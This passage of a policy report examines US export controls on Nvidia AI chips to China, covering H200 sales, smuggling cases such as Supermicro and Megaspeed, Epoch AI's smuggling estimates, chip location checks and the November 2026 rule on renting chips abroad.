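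The two sides disagree about whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to the total supply. IFP argues that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so Huawei would sell everything it makes with or without imports. The tripling of H200 prices supports this, since buyers with an adequate Chinese substitute would be unlikely to pay so much. The price increase does not show what would happen over several years, when a steady supply of Nvidia chips might discourage developers from the hard work of moving their software to Huawei's chips.

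So far the revenue has been small. The $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in that quarter. Selling 879,868 chips at $27,000 each would have brought in nearly $24 billion. But because Nvidia could not make enough of its newer chips for its other customers, selling old stock to China adds more income than making new H200s does.

Chinese companies could remain dependent on American technology only if their government allowed it. The companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, as Huang had said they would, but Chinese officials prevented them from buying many. The US government had hoped that H200 sales would slow China's effort to become independent, but Chinese officials kept steering buyers towards domestic chips. IFP had predicted that sales would not stop this effort. However, it had also expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in significant volumes, because there was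 no restriction on it at the time, and did not foresee how tightly officials would limit imports.

Licensed sales have therefore not caused the large loss of American advantage in IFP's estimates. Its worst cases assumed unlimited exports, whereas BIS approved a quarter of the requests and Chinese officials admitted only a fraction of the approved chips. China's refusal of the rest is weak evidence about the chips' value, given what Chinese companies were willing to pay for them. Supporters of selling could still ask why China would turn away compute said to be so valuable. Its officials may put independence ahead of short-term capability, or may believe that developers can get enough compute elsewhere, for example by renting it abroad.

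The security conditions have had little testing at scale, and the early signs are poor. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 while it was on a US export blacklist. After questioning Huang and Teter under oath in December, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia had "no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia says it has a team to keep its technology from bad actors.

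Making H200s for China can reduce the computing power available to the United States even if the sales fail. The H200 uses the same scarce memory as Nvidia's newer B200. IFP estimated in March that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing performance of those H200s. This assumes that memory suppliers cannot increase their output. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, which on IFP's assumption would have delayed nearly 190,000 B200s. Those H200s are in Hong Kong, and neither country is using them.

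## Chips smuggled into China

H200 prices in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, so anyone who could bring the chips in without a licence stood to earn a great deal. Most known smuggling works by diversion, in which someone redirects legally sold chips to a buyer or country barred from receiving them. Analysts' estimates of the size of this trade, based on court cases, press investigations and customs records, differ widely.

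### How diversion works

Most known smuggling cases begin with a legal sale. A distributor or shell company in a third country, often Malaysia, imports the chips, relabels them and sends them on to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two main routes. Shell companies buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers, while cloud companies acting as fronts order large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers and re-export some of them. A front with a real cloud business is harder to recognise because it has an ordinary reason to order thousands of chips.

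The profits can be large. In one case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers there advertise openly. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces in a non-exhaustive search. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered these data unreliable.

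Courts have confirmed only a small part of the trade. The Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips from this case that are believed, based on the plea deal, to have reached China. Authorities in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. The value of attempted exports can therefore be well above the value of what arrives.

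### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers built by Supermicro, an American company that puts Nvidia's chips into servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

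Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use and then send many of them to China in unmarked boxes. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts the company's orders at 5% of Supermicro's revenue in that period.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors give a figure for deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers arrived. They also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If so, the total was probably above $1.25 billion, but the indictment doesn't itemise those shipments.

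The defendants also allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas of the servers to deceive inspectors. They allegedly placed the replicas in a warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, and prepared some again for a visit by the Commerce Department. An inspector who counts boxes, or even opens a few, can miss this kind of fraud.

Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 10 October 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the other men's guilt or show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said that the alleged conduct broke its rules, and it put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro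 employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, 2026).

### The Megaspeed investigation

In November 2026, US authorities announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, but no charges. Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It supplied chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that Chinese companies could use remotely, which was generally legal.

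Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for are the main reason for the suspicion of smuggling.

Those 50,000 GPUs could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not count. US officials visited a data centre belonging to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in September 2024 and found some chips still in their boxes. The officials suspected the chips might be bound for China but had no conclusive evidence, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*.

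According to the official chronology in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and US officials and Singaporean police then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission.

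In December 2025 Megaspeed said that there was no evidence of illegal chip transfers and that it followed all export rules, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. That month Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. This supports Megaspeed's account, but Nvidia was not a neutral examiner because it had earned billions from these sales.

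C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Ownership matters even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, because the headquarters test also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The case became a political issue after news emerged of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government rejects that suspicion, and Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry says she was not investigated for espionage. Neither her background nor the relationship is evidence of where the chips went.

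### Epoch AI's count of reported cases

Epoch AI's estimate of April 2026 starts from twelve reported cases of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025.

| Reported case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten other cases together | About 27,000 | About 30,000 |
| **Total** | **About 157,000** | **About 282,000** |

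The H100e total is nearly twice the number of chips because much of the hardware in the two big cases was from the Blackwell generation, whose B200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the total equals about a quarter of the compute that China had acquired through legal imports or domestic production.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the total (252,000 of 282,000), but one has produced a single guilty plea and the other no charges. To allow for this, Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the diverted part of the Supermicro purchases and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It also reduces the whole count by about 20% because some reports may be false or exaggerated.

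### The detection rate

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling by dividing the compute in known cases by a detection rate, the share of diverted compute that investigators or journalists have found. It uses a median of about 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI was influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments too.

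A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Take the middle of Epoch AI's range for each of the two large cases:

- **Supermicro:** 75% of 141,000 is about 106,000 H100e.
- **Megaspeed:** 50% of 111,000 is about 55,000.
- **Other cases:** about 30,000.
- **After the 20% reduction:** (106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 is about 153,000.

If investigators found 80% of the trade, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.8, or about 190,000 H100e. If they found 10%, it is about 1.5 million, eight times as many. At the median rate of 25%, it is about 610,000.

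Epoch AI's full model uses Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for every uncertain input thousands of times. Its result from the diversion cases is similar, with a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The outcome of the Megaspeed investigation would change the total less than the detection rate would. At a 25% detection rate, the simplified total falls to about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted no chips and rises to about 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000.

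Dividing by a single rate also assumes that the hidden trade is proportional to the known trade. A scheme worth billions involves more people and paperwork than a sale of 200 chips, so it is probably more likely to be discovered. If most of the very large schemes have already been discovered, this method overstates the total, because 89% of the compute it scales up comes from two of them.

### The estimate from resellers

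Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from the market inside China, multiplying the number of resellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors claiming to sell restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops making the same claim. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 resellers for 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

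Multiplying the middle estimates of about 75 resellers and 1,600 chips per reseller gives 120,000 smuggled chips. This leaves out chips that buyers import themselves. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through resellers, and dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 chips for 2024.

Epoch AI widens the range to 20–200 vendors for 2025 because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also allows for larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in restricted chips entered China in those months. The reseller method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

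Epoch AI then averages random draws from both estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and slightly more than SpaceXAI used.

The combined range is narrower than that of either estimate because, when the two are averaged, a very low draw from one seldom coincides with a very low draw from the other. This narrowing is fully justified only if the two estimates have independent errors, but they share five cases and both draw much of their information from press reports. The combined lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than that of either estimate alone, may therefore be too high.

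### Comparing the estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's reseller model builds on CNAS's work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the CNAS figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
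| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total through 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| 90% interval for that total | No estimate | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, so its average smuggled chip that year counts as 1.7 H100 equivalents, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk.

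The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak corroboration because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from CNAS. A single discovery can also change the estimates substantially. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. It said the Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not publish a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the estimate to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing the power by each chip's rated consumption. If the gigawatts also cover the rest of the server or the cooling, the true number is lower than these figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is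 466,000 chips through 2025, with an upper bound of about 1.1 million, so a figure near two million is not Epoch AI's.

Nvidia takes the opposite view. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays the statement in Spanish. This description would fit the ten smaller cases, but not the Supermicro case if even half of the alleged servers reached China, because those servers alone would amount to about 70,000 H100e.

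Fewer measurements exist for 2026. IFP's projections assumed that smugglers would take 4% of the year's planned American production, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That figure is not based on a count of shipments. Higher prices in China probably encouraged smuggling in 2026, but the prosecutions removed some of the largest known suppliers.

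### Trade and procurement records

Customs data can be used to check for smuggling without relying on indictments or interviews with sellers. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of about $3.2 billion. Smuggling would produce this gap if exporters hid the shipments from Malaysian officials and buyers declared them normally in China, where trading in the chips is legal.

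$3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e at the Supermicro servers' value per H100e. By this rough conversion, one route could account for over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of these servers may also be the ones in the indictments, so adding the two figures together could count them twice.

Such gaps can have innocent causes. Two countries can record the same shipment in different years or under different categories, and goods that pass through a third port may appear under another destination. Server statistics also include machines without restricted chips. The amount is small compared with the trade into Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025 alone. Malaysia was building many data centres, so large imports are not suspicious in themselves.

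C4ADS worked from individual documents and found much smaller quantities. Its September 2026 study identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million of these chips on one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

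C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that many were bought in large orders with many other products, which makes them hard for US regulators to notice. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. Its findings confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions but cannot support an estimate of hundreds of thousands.

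Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found restricted Nvidia chips listed in them years after the controls began. A weapons laboratory can do useful work with a few dozen chips, far fewer than a frontier developer needs. Enforcement could therefore keep large clusters out of China and still fail to keep chips from the military.

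### Enforcement

BIS has few people to look for diverted chips. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that it had only 11 export control officers checking buyers abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. BIS had about $191 million in funding, less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. CNAS calculated in 2025 that three reported smuggling cases had likely made $140 million in profit, more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

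David Peters, who led export enforcement at BIS, told the hearing that smuggling was happening and that stopping diversion was his priority. He suggested that penalties could start at four times the value of an illegal sale. Heavier penalties deter companies with assets in the United States but have little effect on a shell company that closes after a few shipments.

By November 2026, the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a case from this period in which prosecutors accuse three people of trying to obtain chips worth millions of dollars for shipment through Thailand. More prosecutions do not necessarily mean more smuggling, because better enforcement raises the number of known cases even if the trade stays the same. An estimate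 that assumes a fixed detection rate would then rise even though smuggling had not.

Countries on the smuggling routes can also stop shipments. Malaysia requires a permit to move high-performance American chips out of or through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth $13 million that an exporter had declared as computer parts, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

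CNAS recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their reports. A similar programme at the US financial markets regulator has helped to collect at least $7 billion since 2011. Rewards could work well against diversion because the employees, brokers and shippers needed to create a convincing false paper trail know the truth.

### Checking where chips are

Replacing a chip with a replica in a warehouse would be harder if the chip could prove its location. In one method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key so that the server can verify which chip answered.

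The method works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. A reply after 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 750 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay replies from a chip that is where it should be.

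The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips and require chip makers to report credible signs of diversion to the government. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill does not specify a method for the checks and would also accept site inspections or sworn statements. Those alternatives are weaker, since the Supermicro defendants are accused of deceiving inspectors and falsifying documents.

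The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the requirements were untested and might not be workable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Other evidence suggests the technique is practical. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that signal-based checks would also be the cheapest option.

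On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The effect depends largely on which companies this covers. A rule for large cloud providers would address a case like the one alleged against Megaspeed, but it might not cover a small distributor that resells a few hundred chips.

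Supporters in Congress want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass to fund the military. By late November, the Senate's version already contained several measures on China's access to AI chips (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). On 3 December, the head of an advocacy group for AI safety rules estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

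Location checks would also improve estimates of smuggling. If most exported chips had to report their location regularly, officials could count those that stopped reporting instead of guessing a detection rate based on tax evasion. The count would miss chips already in China unless their owners installed the necessary software, which they have no reason to do.

The bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027. Under that system, an advanced processor would need a valid licence to operate and would have to verify it before going online. Legitimate customers would then depend on the licence issuer to keep using chips they had already paid for. A European developer such as Mistral can now keep running its Nvidia chips if deliveries stop, but it would lose that protection under Foster's system.

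## Renting restricted chips in other countries

A location check would catch a smuggled chip but not a rented one, because rented chips stay where the seller delivered them. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, only data crosses the border. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips located in Southeast Asia that they used remotely. Cloud companies generally treated such rentals as legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring a US licence for most large ones.

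### How a rental works

A cloud company with no Chinese parent buys the chips and installs them in a country where it can legally own them. A Chinese developer then rents part of the data centre. Its engineers stay in China, send their code and training data over the network, and download the trained weights. The distance has little effect on training because most of the data moves between chips inside the building.

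Developers can also rent Nvidia's newest chips, already connected and with Nvidia's support. Smugglers and Chinese factories struggle to offer these advantages. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

The trade shows up in import statistics. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips while the United States was tightening its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Megaspeed, the cloud company in the smuggling investigation, shows how large one supplier could be. Nvidia found about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. If they had the same mix as the missing GPUs, they would come to about 190,000 H100e, though some may not have served Chinese customers.

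### Why renting seemed legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends or hands over. A cloud customer receives none of these, only the results of calculations. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) earlier advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

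The headquarters test of October 2023 made the legal position less certain, because it covered chips going "to or for" a Chinese company. A chip bought in Malaysia to serve ByteDance is arguably "for" ByteDance. Lawyers at the time read the phrase more narrowly. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explained it as a way to stop companies from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches.

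In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which, among other things, would have restricted computing services for Chinese customers. Some companies took the announcement to mean that Chinese subsidiaries abroad could now buy chips. BIS corrected this in guidance dated 31 May 2026. It said that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

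BIS could have restricted remote access earlier without a new rule. Carnegie points out that the agency had the authority to attach conditions to chip export licences, which could have barred a foreign data centre from serving Chinese customers. BIS had not used this power against remote access, probably because officials did not yet see renting as an imminent threat.

### Estimates of the rented compute

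In October 2026, IFP estimated rented compute at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported the estimate in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post. ChinaTalk has published two estimates of its own, in April and November.

| Estimate | Rented compute, H100e | Share of China's total compute |
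|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Over 0.9 million (a third of 2.8 million) | More than a third |
| IFP, for 2026 | 1 million | 22% (1 ÷ 4.6) |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |
| IFP, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% (2.8 ÷ 8.8) |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's compute that is rented fell from over a third to a fifth within seven months, because its new model uses a much higher figure for China's total compute. The estimated amount of rented compute probably rose slightly. The estimates for 2026 therefore agree better on how much compute China rents than on what share of its total compute is rented.

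By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips provide a fifth of total national compute but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models. The shares differ because a chip in a small, isolated cluster adds to the total but is of little use for a large training run.

None of these figures comes from a count of rental contracts. In April, ChinaTalk named remote access and smuggling as the two largest sources of uncertainty in its estimate. Import records show how many chips reached Malaysia but not who logs in to them. Contracts are usually private, and an operator can move capacity from one customer to another without shipping anything. A Chinese company can also rent through an intermediary, so even the operator may not know the final user. Some chips may also be counted twice, because a chip missing from a Malaysian data centre's records could be on its way to China or in use at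 another site.

IFP made its 2027 forecast before the new rule, so it gives a rough idea of how much compute the rule could take away. Rented compute accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that IFP expected China to add. If China lost all its rented compute and replaced none of it, it would have 6 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million, which is still 30% more than its 2026 total including rentals.

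### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

The rule's central measure applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

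Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the limit in chips. For the H100 this is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses it. National Law Review did the same for other hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

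Four Nvidia racks, each with 72 B300s, are enough. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed each customer more than twice that much in new chips every year without a licence.

BIS counts everything that covered companies receive at one data centre, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit together. It also combines the totals for "linked data centres", sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. An operator with ten linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies counts as providing 5,000.

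Splitting a large rental into clusters that stay under the limit would be impractical at the current scale. One million H100e would fill over 1,300 clusters of 757, and no two clusters could be linked. A developer could still use one such cluster to run experiments or serve a small model.

### What a supplier has to know

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 2,000 B300s to a cloud company in Japan. To show that it had no knowledge of a forbidden use, the server maker must find out how the cloud company checks its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings.

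If the cloud company can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knew about a forbidden use unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives both companies a reason to collect records, but the records may still be false, and the smuggling cases show how much effort people will put into faking them.

The rule also covers indirect access. WilmerHale warns that suppliers may have to examine permitted customers who use the data centre to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

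The duty continues after the sale. If the Japanese company later starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The rule applies to whoever holds the chips then, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* exemption, which frees some foreign products from the controls if they contain only a small share of American parts.

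### Existing rentals and recommender systems

Data centres that already provide significant compute to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a growing cloud company, which needs new chips to keep up with its competitors, but less so to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

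BIS reviews these applications case by case. ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding them and that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. The review policy could matter more than the threshold, because approving most applications would mainly give officials a list of who rents what, whereas refusing most would end most of the large rentals.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or advertisements that a user sees, are exempt. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems at a very large scale. Covered companies may use the data centre's computing only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, so a company could not use the same cluster to recommend videos and train a language model, even at different times. Outsiders would find this hard to check because both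 jobs run on the same chips.

### Licences for five countries

A separate requirement depends on where the chips are going, whoever uses them. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A supplier would need one even for a Malaysian hospital group with no Chinese customers. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies.

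Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips, the parties and the final destination. The data-centre rule still applies to these buyers, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to ByteDance.

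When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licences for these countries, it considers the strength of each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to National Law Review. A government can thus help its data centres get chips by policing the chips more strictly. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules.

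### Data centres in the United States

The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The chips never leave the United States, so nobody exports them. Nor is the rental an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a transfer within a foreign country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point.

Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, but there is much less information about this. They are likely to prefer other countries because US officials have more legal and practical means of collecting intelligence at home. That preference may weaken if data centres outside the United States turn them away.

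### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. In its view, chips were already "for" a Chinese company if that company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than 50% of the total compute. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

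The old and new tests cover different rentals. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s uses about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but its 60% share makes it the primary user under the old requirement. If it rents 1,000 of 10,000 H100s, it exceeds the new threshold but uses only a tenth of the data centre's capacity.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable". The main evidence against them is that BIS had told companies that computing capacity was not subject to the rules, and that the 2023 text never mentioned computing services. A data centre that relied on this and now reports itself would admit to breaking a rule it had good reason to think did not apply. If it stays silent but applies for a licence to continue, the application will reveal the rental anyway.

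A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's powers to cover access to controlled technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

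This does not settle the question, since an agency may support a bill only to remove doubt. BIS can also argue that the new rule controls chips and not services, because the licence requirement applies to an export, re-export or transfer. That argument is strongest for future sales, where BIS could already refuse a licence or attach conditions, and weakest for chips that a data centre installed years ago and still uses in the same way, because no one is exporting or transferring them. WilmerHale found that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for such a data centre would lift.

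A court might one day rule on this, but the threat of losing future chip supplies already deters operators. Even if an operator won its case, Nvidia's distributors might no longer want to sell to it.

### Reactions in China

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November, saying that the United States had gone against an understanding between the two presidents and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. It did not say what they would be. 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) carries the full statement. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

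Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" no matter when a company began "leasing or building capacities outside of China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He expected delays in training Tencent's next models. Tencent was less worried about its cloud business. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said this business mainly runs inference, which now needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

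Tencent had reason to reassure investors about revenue because shares in Chinese cloud companies had fallen the day before. Its admission about training is more convincing because the company gained nothing by making it. The difference also fits how developers use rented chips, since they train models abroad and run much of the inference at home.

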